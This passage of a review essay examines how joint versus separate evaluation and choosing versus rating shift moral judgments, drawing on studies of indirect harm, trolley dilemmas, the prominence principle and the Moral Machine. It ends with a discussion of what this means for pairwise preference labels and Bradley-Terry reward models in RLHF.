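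One identified patient also did no better than three unidentified ones in separate evaluation. The ratings were about equal in both studies, and the three COVID-19 patients got a slightly larger share of the budget, 33.1% against 27.9%. These studies support the claim that comparison favors the larger group, but not the claim that a single identified victim attracts more help in separate evaluation. They don't directly contradict Kogut and Ritov, because Kogut and Ritov compared one identified child with several identified children and measured donations.

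### Who decides which option people should choose?

Whether these results support the want/should proposition depends on which option is the should option. In the public-cause studies, the researchers relied on their own assumptions about which cause mattered more. Kahneman and Ritov hypothesized that human health and safety would matter more to people than unfamiliar species, and Kahneman and colleagues "surmised" that health had a higher general priority. These were reasonable predictions about people's preferences, but the researchers didn't ask participants which cause they thought they should support.

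The importance ratings are the nearest substitute for "should" and "want" labels, but they don't settle the matter. In 1994, visitors who rated a series of headlines gave Florida's coral reefs an average of 5.66 and myeloma among the elderly 5.37. Using these ratings as labels would make the reefs the "should" option, so a shift toward myeloma in joint evaluation would count against the proposition.

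In the experiment on Asian reefs, the importance ratings reversed. People who saw one problem at a time rated the reefs as more important, while people who evaluated their second problem with both in mind rated myeloma as more important. Asking a separate group to label the options, as Milkman and her co-authors did with films, isn't enough if that group's answers also depend on evaluation mode. Labels from joint evaluation would make myeloma the should option, so it would be unsurprising if people who compared the problems preferred it. Researchers would need to collect labels in both modes and check whether they agree.

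The case for treating "help more people" as a should option is stronger. Erlandsson points out that most people think helping more people is preferable to helping fewer. But Erlandsson relied mainly on joint-evaluation responses to judge how easily people could justify the competing considerations, and didn't ask participants which project they felt obliged to support. Not asking matters most for the 70% who chose one relative over three strangers, because they may have given in to affection or may have believed they had a duty to their family.

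## Does comparison change judgments of wrongdoing and moral dilemmas?

A person choosing between helping one relative and helping three strangers may believe that family comes first or that every life counts equally. Either choice can be what the person thinks they should do, so the want/should proposition doesn't predict which one comparison will favor. Studies of wrongdoing and moral dilemmas involve many conflicts of this kind, in which giving one moral consideration more weight means giving another less.

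### Harm through an intermediary

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which then raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept manufacturing the drugs and probably shared in the profit, but it had not raised the price itself. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) used a fictional version of the case to test whether people excuse harm that a company does through someone else.

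They recruited 150 people online to read about company X, which sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In the direct version, X raised the price to $9. In the indirect version, X sold the rights to company Y, which raised the price to $15 to recover its costs. The indirect version was worse for patients. People who saw only one version rated X's behavior from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). People who saw both compared X's behavior in the two versions on a scale from −5 (much more unethical in the direct version) to 5 (much more unethical in the indirect version).

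Two similar experiments, with 165 and 69 people, were about a developer with toxic land and an electricity producer with a coal-fired plant. Again, the company either caused harm itself or sold the property to another company that caused more harm.

| | Direct harm, rated alone | Larger indirect harm, rated alone | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug price | 6.85 | 5.05 | +0.94 |
| Toxic land | 7.09 | 5.80 | +1.17 |
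| Air pollution | 6.92 | 5.21 | +2.81 |

In all three experiments, people who saw only one version judged company X more leniently when another company did the harm, while people who saw both versions blamed X more for the larger harm. Comparison shifted their attention from how directly X acted to how much harm followed.

The response scale changed along with the evaluation mode in this experiment, but it stayed the same in another. Paharia and her co-authors asked 743 people how likely they would be, from 0 to 10, to hire a cleaner directly for $7 an hour or through a firm for $6.50. The minimum wage was $8. In separate evaluation, people were slightly more willing to use the firm (3.61 against 3.05, p = .06). In joint evaluation, they were more willing to hire the cleaner directly (3.92 against 3.44, p < .04). The differences are small, but this is one of the few cases in which comparison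 moved people toward a moral option that would cost them money.

Evaluability can explain much of this. A reader who knows that a pill used to cost $3 can tell that $9 and $15 are both steep increases, but she may not react much more strongly to $15 than to $9 until she sees them together. The same is true of two wages below the legal minimum.

Paharia and colleagues suspected that people excused indirect harm because, when they read only about the sale, they didn't ask why X sold. To test this, they suggested to some participants, either before or after they rated X, that X might have wanted to avoid bad press. The final price was $9 in every version. The average rating was 5.42 among people who considered this motive before rating X and 4.40 among those who considered it afterwards, compared with 6.36 for direct price increases. A hint about motive therefore had part of the effect of comparison,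 although nobody saw a second option.

### When the harm is equal

The indirect harm was also larger in the drug-price experiment, so the result doesn't show whether people who compared the cases ignored directness or gave it less weight than the price. Paharia and her co-authors therefore ran two more experiments in which the final price was always $9. In one, 518 Kentucky residents each rated a single version. In the other, 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated four versions together, on the same scale.

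| What company X did | Rated alone | Rated together |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to Y, which raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing that Y would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid Y to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw all four versions were lenient toward X only when X might not have known what Y would do. They apparently treated directness as a clue to what X knew and controlled. People who saw one version still excused X somewhat when Y was carrying out a contract. The two samples were very different, so each group's results are better evidence than the comparison between them.

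Other kinds of directness still matter in joint evaluation. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated part of a 2002 study by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron. People compared two acts with equally bad results. In one scenario, an official breaks the rules to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can either lower the patient's priority score by 20 points, which is the direct act, or raise everyone else's by 20. Two samples, 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, both tended to judge the direct act worse. The effect was about two-thirds as large as in the original study (roughly 0.46 standard deviations against 0.70), but it was clearly present even though everyone saw the two acts side by side.

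Paharia and her co-authors regard leniency toward indirect harm as a bias, since few people would argue that a mobster is less guilty because he used a hit man. But they don't conclude that joint evaluation is always better, because comparison may also lead people to discount something important that they grasp best by intuition.

### The candidate with a conviction

Comparison also favored the larger outcome in Lowenthal's voting study. People favored the candidate with a clean record and 1,000 promised jobs when they judged the candidates separately, but the one with a misdemeanor conviction and 5,000 promised jobs when they compared the two.

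If integrity is the moral attribute, this result is a counterexample to the idea that comparison strengthens moral considerations. Voters who might have rejected a lawbreaker judged alone accepted him once they could see that his opponent, who had a clean record, would bring fewer jobs. But the result supports the idea if public benefit is the moral attribute. The convicted candidate would bring work to another 4,000 people, and a voter who supports him may be putting their livelihoods ahead of her own distaste.

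Both labels are open to doubt. A voter may hope to get one of the 5,000 jobs herself, which would make her motive partly selfish. She may also think a misdemeanor, a minor offense, has no bearing on how someone would serve in Congress. A conviction for taking bribes would test integrity better, but it would also give voters a reason to doubt the promise of jobs.

Evaluability explains the result whichever label is right, because a conviction is easier to judge alone than a number of jobs. Hsee and colleagues point out that yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an accountant has a license, are often easy to judge alone because people know the alternative. If this explains the reversal, comparison will tend to favor moral considerations expressed as unfamiliar numbers over plain facts about a person or an act, even when the plain fact matters more.

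### Two trolley problems

The most detailed study of competing moral principles uses trolley problems, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person to save five.

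Barak-Corren and Bazerman, working with Chia-Jung Tsay and Fiery Cushman, adapted these cases:

- **Divert:** An empty boxcar is heading toward three workers. Flipping a switch sends it down a side track, where it kills one other worker.
- **Drop:** An empty boxcar is heading toward five workers. Flipping a switch opens a trap door under a large man, who falls onto the track and dies. His body slows the boxcar enough for the five to escape.

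Both cases involve a switch, so a participant who treats them differently can't be reacting to the thought of pushing someone by hand.

Utilitarianism, in the simple form used here, favors the act with the best overall result, which means the fewest deaths. Both switches pass this test when judged separately. The action principle forbids harmful acts even when they prevent greater harm, so it rules out both.

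The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, forbids intended harm, including harm used as a means to a good end. It allows harm that is a side effect of doing enough good. It rules out Drop, because the plan works only if the boxcar hits the man. It permits Divert, because the three workers would escape just as well if the side track were empty.

In joint evaluation, participants imagined standing between the two tracks with both emergencies unfolding and time to flip only one switch.

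| Choice | Deaths the participant causes | Deaths the participant intends | Total deaths | Principle that favors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1 | 1 | 4 | Utilitarianism |
| Divert | 1 | 0 | 6 | Intention principle |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | Action principle |

The totals include the workers on the other track. Flipping the Drop switch, for example, kills one man and leaves three workers to die. Divert saves three people instead of the usual five because, if both switches saved five, a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer either, and choosing Divert would be consistent with both utilitarianism and the intention principle.

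### How people chose

In the first experiment, 300 online participants said what they would do. In the second, 201 people said what they would do and another 309 said what they should do, not counting people who failed an attention check.

| | Drop, seen alone | Divert, seen alone | Drop, joint | Divert, joint | Neither, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "would" | 41.0% | 75.5% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 37.2% |
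| Second experiment, "would" | 41.4% | 87.5% | 42.5% | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| Second experiment, "should" | 38.4% | 73.0% | 45.6% | 19.0% | 35.6% |

Support for Divert fell from 75.5% to 18.1%, but this overstates how many people changed their minds. Someone who would flip either switch if it were the only one available can flip only one here, and has a good reason to choose Drop because it saves more people.

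Some people would divert but not drop, as the intention principle recommends. If the groups in the first experiment were alike, these people made up at least 34.5% of participants (75.5 − 41.0). All of them should choose Divert in joint evaluation if they stick to their views, but only 18.1% of participants did. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives minimums of 46.1% and 34.6%, but the actual shares were 23.0% and 19.0%. In each sample, nearly half or more of these people seem to have abandoned the distinction between diverting and dropping when they saw both cases.

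Many people moved to inaction in joint evaluation. In the first experiment, 24.5% of people who saw only Divert refused to flip the switch. If views were stable, at most 24.5% would refuse both switches in joint evaluation, but 37.2% did. The share choosing Drop rose much less, from 41.0% to 44.7%. The increases in inaction and Drop were more even among people who said what they should do.

Barak-Corren and her co-authors describe people splitting into two camps, one holding that killing to save more people is always justified and the other that it never is. This split may help people see where they disagree, but it can also make agreement harder. Divert was the least popular choice in every sample, although it might have served as a compromise because its six deaths lie halfway between four and eight.

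The answers about what people should do are especially hard to reconcile with the want/should proposition. If comparison mainly moved people from what they want to what they think they should do, asking directly about "should" ought to produce much the same answers in both modes. Instead, comparison changed people's view of what they should do. Among people who saw one case, 73.0% said they should divert and 38.4% said they should drop, but among people who saw both, Drop was more than twice as popular as Divert.

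### Choosing between two harmful acts

In the second experiment, participants who had seen both cases then had to choose again, supposing that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose Drop and 20 chose Divert. Adding these answers to everyone else's first choices gives about 65% for Drop in both samples, and roughly half as much for Divert.

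A third experiment, with 330 people, left out inaction from the start. People who saw only one case rated how moral it would be to flip the switch on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.04 for Divert and 5.00 for Drop. People who compared the cases judged Drop slightly more moral, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5 (p = .035). This is a full reversal, but it is weak, and the two groups used different response scales.

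Many people seem to reason that if they must kill someone, they should at least save as many others as possible. Comparison may not fully explain this. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that when people have to do some harm, they can favor trade-offs they would refuse if they could avoid doing harm altogether. So taking away the option of doing nothing could by itself have increased support for Drop.

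People who chose Drop second may still have taken the action principle seriously. A pacifist who has to fight may want to end the war as quickly as possible and still believe that nobody should have made him fight.

### Principles that people can state

According to Barak-Corren and Bazerman, people who face both cases together look for a principle they can state and would accept on reflection. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, and each leads to the same judgment about both cases. The intention principle is harder to arrive at. In a 2006 study by Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, most people who judged such cases differently couldn't explain why, and only a small minority clearly appealed to intention.

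This account explains the rise in inaction better than the alternatives. If comparison only made the numbers easier to judge, or only weakened people's emotional aversion to dropping a man, Drop should have gained the most. But some people may have chosen inaction just to avoid a horrible decision, and the experiments didn't measure whether participants could state any of the principles. Researchers could test the account further by giving some people a one-sentence version of the intention principle before they choose. If support for Divert recovered, the others had probably lacked the words for the principle; otherwise, people may simply find it unconvincing.

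Favoring principles that people can state is different from favoring morality. Utilitarianism, the action principle and the intention principle are all moral principles, and philosophers have defended each of them. People who drop the intention principle become more consistent, but their judgments improve only if that principle was wrong.

A principle that is easy to state can also be a bad one. An executive at a company like Merck who compares several sales might decide that a company is never responsible for what its buyers do, and he could apply that rule consistently. Conversely, a teacher may sense that one late student deserves an extension and another doesn't, without being able to say why. If she considers the two requests together, she might grant both or refuse both, losing a fair distinction.

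The account fits the drug-price study, because "more harm is worse" is easier to defend than "harm is less bad if someone else does it". It explains the candidate study less well. "Vote for the person who will create more jobs" and "don't elect people who break the law" are about equally easy to state, so something else, such as evaluability, must explain why people preferred the candidate who would create more jobs.

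### Later tests

More recent experiments have used the same response scale in both modes. In *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) asked 305 people to rate how morally right it was to kill one person to save others. Each of six pairs of scenarios included an indirect killing that saved five people and a direct, brutal killing that saved 100.

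| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Joint evaluation | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The shift between modes was statistically significant (p = .01), but the ratings in joint evaluation were almost equal. Comparison removed the penalty for directness, but people still did not judge as utilitarians, who would strongly prefer saving 100 people to saving five. The rating of the indirect killing changed more, falling by 0.82 points, while the rating of the direct killing rose by 0.46. This resembles the move toward inaction in the trolley study, where seeing Drop made many people reject Divert as well. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) also found a reversal when the same people judged the killings in both modes.

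Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, studied a more realistic conflict, between survival and suffering. In one of their studies, 126 people rated how ethical it would be to fund cancer programs. Within each of nine pairs, one program saved more patients, and the other spared patients a symptom such as migraine or depression. People who saw one program at a time rated the two kinds about equally, but those who saw them in pairs rated the programs that saved more patients as more ethical, with an average of about 6.6 points compared with 5.5 for the others.

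About half of the original participants failed a comprehension check, but including them made little difference to the results. The people who saw one program at a time later saw all the others, so their evaluations were partly joint.

Saving lives and relieving suffering are both easy to state as principles, so the need for a statable principle doesn't explain why survival gained weight when people compared the options. Lemli and Landy favor an explanation based on evaluability. They described survival with a number and suffering in words, and people may need a comparison to appreciate the number. A version that gave the number of days in pain and described the chance of survival in words would help show whether comparison adds weight to survival or to whatever is expressed as a number.

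A conference paper, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), tests whether comparison makes people more consistent. In its main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent. Participants then judged the cases again, either one at a time or with each pair on one screen. The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences within the five pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 25.

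| Second round | Score in first round | Score in second round | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Pairs on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Pairs on one screen, after a question about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Seeing the pairs together reduced inconsistency significantly more than seeing the cases one at a time again. Also showing people their earlier answers and asking whether those answers were consistent did not reduce it significantly further (p = .069). Part of the improvement evidently came from having a second chance to think. Among people who saw the pairs together without this extra question, a quarter of the inconsistent answers stayed exactly as inconsistent as before.

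A person can become consistent by approving of both acts in a pair or by condemning both, so a lower score doesn't show whether people have become stricter or more lenient. The score also depends on the researchers' view that the cases are equivalent, which can itself be a moral question. Someone who accepts the intention principle would deny that Drop and Divert are equivalent, and would see no inconsistency in flipping one switch but not the other.

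## Does choosing give ethics more weight than rating does?

People who saw those pairs of cases on one screen used the same six-point scale as everyone else, so the scale can't explain why their answers became more consistent. With pairwise labels, annotators see two options together and also have to choose one instead of rating each one. Having to choose might affect moral judgment even if seeing the options together had no effect.

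Research on response scales suggests that choosing affects judgment, but not always in favor of ethics. According to the best-known theory, choosing gives more weight than rating does to whichever attribute people already consider most important.

### The prominence principle

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic proposed the prominence principle in 1988. It holds that the attribute people consider most important counts for more when they choose than when they match. In a matching task, a person sees two options with one value missing and fills in the value that would make the options equally attractive.

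Hsee and colleagues describe one of the original examples, about two candidates for a job as a production engineer:

| | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

Most people who chose between the two picked A, who had the better technical score. Other people saw the same scores with one missing, and the numbers they filled in typically implied a preference for B.

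Some invented weights show how an answer to the matching task can imply a preference. Suppose a participant gives technical skill a weight of 0.6 and human relations a weight of 0.4, and must fill in A's technical score. B's 15-point lead in human relations is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6. A needs a 10-point technical lead to match it, because 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she writes 88. A's real score is 86, which implies that she would have preferred B. If she chooses instead, and choosing raises the weight of technical skill to 0.75, A's real lead of 8 points is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 and B's lead is worth 0.25 × 15 = 3.75, so she hires A. She switches from B to A once the technical weight passes 15/23, or about 0.65.

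In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic explains why choosing might give ethics more weight than rating does. Someone who has to choose can take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easier to do and to justify than working out how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. In a 1975 experiment, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until they found them equally attractive, and later asked them to choose between the matched options. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as a typist's accuracy rather than speed, whereas people with no preference should have chosen more or less at random.

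### Lives against money

Another of the 1988 examples involved an attribute closer to a moral one. One of two highway safety programs would save more lives, but at a higher cost per life saved. Of the people who chose between the programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Of those who instead filled in a missing value to make the programs equally attractive, only 4% gave answers that implied the same preference. For example, the program that saved more lives cost $55 million. Someone who said it would have to cost $40 million to be as attractive as the cheaper program evidently considered $55 million too much.

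Here people put lives ahead of money when choosing, presumably because they considered lives more important. The same principle predicts the opposite for people who care most about money. For the hotel buyer with two towel suppliers, choosing should help the supplier with the clean record if she cares most about clean rivers, but the polluter if she cares most about cost, even though she might have offered a good deal extra for clean towels if asked to name a price. If 70 of 100 buyers put cost first, choosing could therefore reduce the clean supplier's total support while strengthening it among the other 30.

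The prominence principle differs from the want/should proposition, under which the should attribute has an advantage in joint evaluation even if people don't consider it the most important. To test the prominence principle with ethical products, researchers would need to ask people which attribute matters most to them, not which option they think they should buy.

It is also unclear whether rating counts as matching. Slovic puts rating scales in the same group as cash values. Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins, who extended the principle in 1993, distinguished qualitative tasks from quantitative ones. Their qualitative tasks included choosing and saying how strongly one prefers an option, and their quantitative tasks included matching and naming an equivalent sum of money. Someone who scores one option from 1 to 7 gives a number but doesn't have to work out how many dollars a life is worth.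 The difference between choosing and rating may therefore be much smaller than the gap between 67% and 4%.

### Choosing and rating with every option in view

*Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals* (Nowlis and Simonson, 1997) compared choices with ratings more directly. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which all participants saw several products together. Those who chose one product favored cheaper brands, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favored better, more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups evaluated the products jointly, so the response scale must have caused the reversal.

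Evaluability doesn't explain this result. Most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, and the reversal was no weaker when Nowlis and Simonson told participants that prices ranged from $99 to $299. Similar information had eliminated the reversal in the CD changer experiment.

Nowlis and Simonson distinguish between comparable and enriched attributes. People can compare comparable attributes, such as price, quickly and precisely, and these count for more in choices. Enriched attributes, such as brand name, are harder to compare but mean more on their own, and they count for more when people evaluate products individually.

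On this account, whether choosing gives ethics more weight than rating does would depend on how people learn about the ethical attribute. If one clothing company pays its workers $2 an hour more than another, a shopper can compare the two wages as easily as two prices. A company's reputation for treating its workers well is harder to compare, like a brand name. Choosing should therefore give more weight to wages than rating does, and less weight to reputation. The prominence principle implies instead that a shopper who cares most about reputation should favor the company with the better reputation more when choosing than when rating.

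Some of Erlandsson's results on medical projects also distinguish the effect of choosing from the effect of comparing. People who rated two projects side by side slightly favored three strangers over one relative, but most of those who had to choose picked the relative. Ratings hardly differed between women and men, but most people picked the women when they had to choose. These choices fit the prominence principle if people consider family ties more important than numbers, and if sex acted as a tiebreaker. They don't fit the idea that choosing makes people more impartial, or that it consistently favors saving more lives.

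### The gamble experiments

The oldest research on choosing and pricing used gambles, and it shows how easily researchers can confuse response scale with evaluation mode. In one experiment, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, each chip was worth 25 cents:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
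| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. People chose them about equally often, but they named a higher selling price for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

Slovic's explanation is compatibility, which means that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A selling price and a cash prize are both in money, so people who name a price give more weight to the size of the prize. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% for bets with cash prizes to 24% for bets with prizes such as a dinner for two.

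Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, suspected that evaluation mode caused the classic reversal between choosing and pricing gambles. People who choose between gambles normally see both, while people who price them often consider one at a time. When Schmeltzer and colleagues kept the mode constant, the reversal disappeared. People who evaluated gambles separately preferred the riskier ones, and people who evaluated them in pairs preferred the safer ones, whether they were choosing or naming prices.

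The response scale can still matter when everyone sees the same options. Preferences reversed with both options in view in the cases of the engineers, the microwaves, and O'Donnell and Evers's can opener and chocolate bar. In the last case, ratings agreed with choices and only questions about worth produced a different result, so the response scale may matter most when it also changes the question.

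### Moral attitudes in ratings and prices

Irwin and Baron (2001), in *Response mode effects and moral values*, ran five studies testing response scales with ethical attributes. People's ratings of how likely they were to buy a product reflected their moral attitudes better than the prices they named. Moral considerations were especially unlikely to affect the price when people priced a product as a whole.

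One explanation is compatibility. A shopper who objects to child labor might say she is very unlikely to buy a shirt made by children. But if she has to say what the shirt is worth, she may think about the fabric and what other shirts cost, and name an ordinary price.

Other people object to the question. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on values that people refuse to trade, describes surveys that asked how much money respondents would accept in return for changes to the environment. Some respondents wrote long diatribes in the margins about how insensitive the researchers were. They may have cared more than anyone else in the survey, but a researcher who needs a dollar figure would have trouble including their responses.

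Irwin and Baron's results complicate the prominence principle, because ratings and prices are both supposed to be forms of matching, yet ethics influenced the ratings more than the prices. The results don't show whether choosing gives ethics more weight than rating does. Together with the highway safety result, they may show only that asking people to name exact amounts is a bad way to find out about their moral concerns.

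### Ratings that cost nothing

Auger and Devinney (2007), in *Do what consumers say matter?*, suspected instead that the ratings were misleading. Most research on ethical shopping asks people how much they care about an issue or whether they intend to buy ethical products, which lets them express as much concern as they like. Auger and Devinney compared answers to these simple questions with estimates of how much people would pay for a product's social features, made in a setting where no answer was the socially acceptable one. They found that the simple questions considerably overstated people's intentions and were too unreliable to be useful in practice.

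Both pairs of researchers found more moral concern in ratings than in prices, but they disagree about which measure is misleading. Checking which measure agrees with people's stated attitudes can't settle this. People give up nothing by stating an attitude or giving a rating, so someone who exaggerates her concern about child labor in one will probably exaggerate it in the other, and the two answers will agree.

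Ratings also let people avoid trade-offs. A coffee drinker can rate both a fair-trade coffee and a cheaper one 7 out of 7. If she has to choose, she must decide whether fair trade is worth the extra $2. This is a reason to expect ethics to carry less weight in choices than in ratings, at least when the ethical option is worse in some other respect.

When the ethical option is no worse in other ways, choosing could give ethics more weight than rating does. If two coffees taste the same and cost the same, someone who cares only slightly about fair trade has no reason not to pick the fair-trade one. Perhaps 90% of people would pick it, although many of them would not pay even 10 cents more for it. An imaginary choice also has no more consequences than a rating, since anyone who wants to impress a researcher can choose the fair-trade coffee without having to buy it. Auger and Devinney's objection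 to answers without consequences therefore applies to many choices too.

### Ruling products out

People don't always treat choosing some options as equivalent to rejecting the others. A 2009 press release, *Green marketers should take cue from ten commandments*, describes a study in which Julie Irwin and Rebecca Naylor asked consumers to sort real shampoo bottles. Some people had to put the bottles that interested them into a bin, and others the bottles that did not. The people excluding bottles paid much more attention to whether the companies tested on animals than the people including them, who almost completely ignored it. Irwin and Naylor found the same difference with other kinds of products.

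Irwin's explanation is that people tend to think of morality in terms of "don'ts". Many moral rules forbid something, so people may be more likely to remember them when they look for a reason to refuse. If so, ethics may influence the answer to "Which of these would you refuse to buy?" more than the answer to "Which of these would you buy?", even when there are only two products and each answer implies the other.

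Sorting lets a shopper exclude every bottle, but an ordinary choice does not. If she has to choose between two shampoos whose makers both test on animals, her choice doesn't show that she morally objects to both. She could express that objection by giving both a low rating.

### Guilt and pride in choosing

A person who chooses is also responsible for the result, which may make her feel guilty or proud. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, illustrate this with an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which a woman called Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides it equally.

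Suppose the sum is $10, each dollar she gets is worth 1 unit to her, and keeping everything would cost her 7 units in guilt:

| | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for Norma, nothing for her friend | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 |
| $5 each | 5 | 5 |

Norma chooses the equal split because 5 is more than 3. She would be happier if someone else gave her all of the money, but an economist who observed her choice might conclude that she would also want the government to divide it equally.

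Asking her whether she wants to hand over the decision doesn't help. If she knows the other person will give her everything, handing over the decision also leaves her friend with nothing, and she feels just as guilty.

Bernheim and colleagues state the problem more generally. Let U(X, x) be a person's well-being when she picks option x from a set of options X. Her choice shows only that, given X, her pick is at least as good for her as the other options in X. Adding any amount W(X) that depends on the set but not on her pick, such as the stress of having to decide, changes her well-being equally whichever option she picks, so she makes the same choice. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether she would be better off with a different set of options, or with no choice at all.

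To get round this, Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people either divided money with a partner or had a computer do it for them. They asked participants what feelings they expected from each outcome, and used their choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered. Participants were better off with any given division when the computer picked it than when they did, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. Choices therefore overstated how much people benefited from the more equal option compared with the less equal one. Sometimes people chose the more equal option even though they would have preferred the computer to assign them the less equal one.

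When the computer decided, participants were no longer responsible for the choice, but they also didn't see the alternative. Bernheim and colleagues found that merely knowing about a more profitable alternative made people worse off, so part of the difference may come from seeing the alternative and the rest from choosing.

The experiment supports the idea that choosing can favor fairness when the chooser would profit from being unfair. Someone who only rates an unequal division that someone else made has less reason to feel guilty about it. Whether guilt distorts the result depends on what the researcher wants to know. Norma's choice is a misleading measure of how much she benefits from an equal split, but it may reflect what she thinks she ought to do with the money more accurately than a rating that leaves out her guilt.

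### Two options and no tie

Forced choices also prevent people from saying that two options should count equally. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about self-driving cars, collected millions of answers to dilemmas in which a car would kill different people or animals depending on whether it swerved or continued. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of debates about such cars, reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare women over men and the rich over the poor.

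Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine's format had produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. Their main complaint, as reported in Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, was that the format had no option for treating both sides equally. In several studies with a revised format, they found that people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat human lives equally. They also pointed out that a preference for inequality would contradict a principle found in the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

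Several of the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), published a reply in the same volume of *Nature*. The dispute is partly about how people who believe in equal treatment answer when they can't say so. Suppose they answer at random, and everyone else wants to spare the young. If 10% of people want to spare the young, 55% of the answers will favor the young, because half of the remaining 90% will also choose that answer by chance. For 75% of the answers to favor the young, half of all participants would have to want this. A large majority of answers favoring the young would then be good evidence that many people reject equal treatment.

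But people who believe in equal treatment may not answer at random. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age may still save a child over the child's grandfather when forced to pick one. If everyone reasoned this way, all the forced choices would favor the child, even though nobody wanted engineers to program that preference into a car. Both sets of results could then be accurate, one about which way people lean when they have to choose and the other about the rule they want cars to follow.

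Equal treatment also needs a practical meaning, because a car that must hit someone can't save both people. It could mean that the car always stays in its lane and brakes. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which people preferred this as the default, whether or not it led to the best outcome. Such a car would ignore the age, sex and wealth of the people in front of it. It would also ignore their number, although the preference for saving more lives was among the strongest in the Moral Machine experiment.

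## Do pairwise preference labels weight moral considerations more than ratings do?

An annotator who compares two AI answers is in much the same position as a participant in the Moral Machine experiment. She sees two options and usually has to pick one, even if she would rather treat them alike. But developers may use her choice to train a model that answers millions of people. If comparing or choosing changes how much weight she gives to ethics, the model may learn the same weighting.

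### From labels to a reward model

Developers commonly use labels to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way of learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of answers or, in some cases, rate single ones.

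For pairwise labels, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula. If d is answer A's score minus answer B's score, then:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, developers adjust the scores until the labels they collected are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 annotators preferred A, for example, the best-fitting lead is 1.

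Pairwise labels depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing, so the labels alone can't show whether both answers were kind or both were cruel. Ratings can show this, but a thumbs-up may mean different things to different people, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*.

Developers can train a reward model to predict annotators' ratings directly, or they can first convert the ratings into preferences. If an annotator gives response A 5 out of 7 and response B 4, A wins, and if both get 5, they tie. *DARC* (2026), a paper about disagreement among annotators, counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averages over annotators.

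Converting ratings to pairwise preference labels discards the size of the gap between them. An annotator who gives a kind answer 7 and a cruel one 1 has no more influence than one who gives the clearer of two answers 5 and the other 4. The cruel answer will still get a much lower score if nearly every annotator rates it below the kind one, because near-unanimous labels imply a large gap in score.

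*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and pairwise comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. Its model assumes that the same underlying scores produce both kinds of label. That assumption would be wrong if annotators weighted morality differently in comparisons and ratings.

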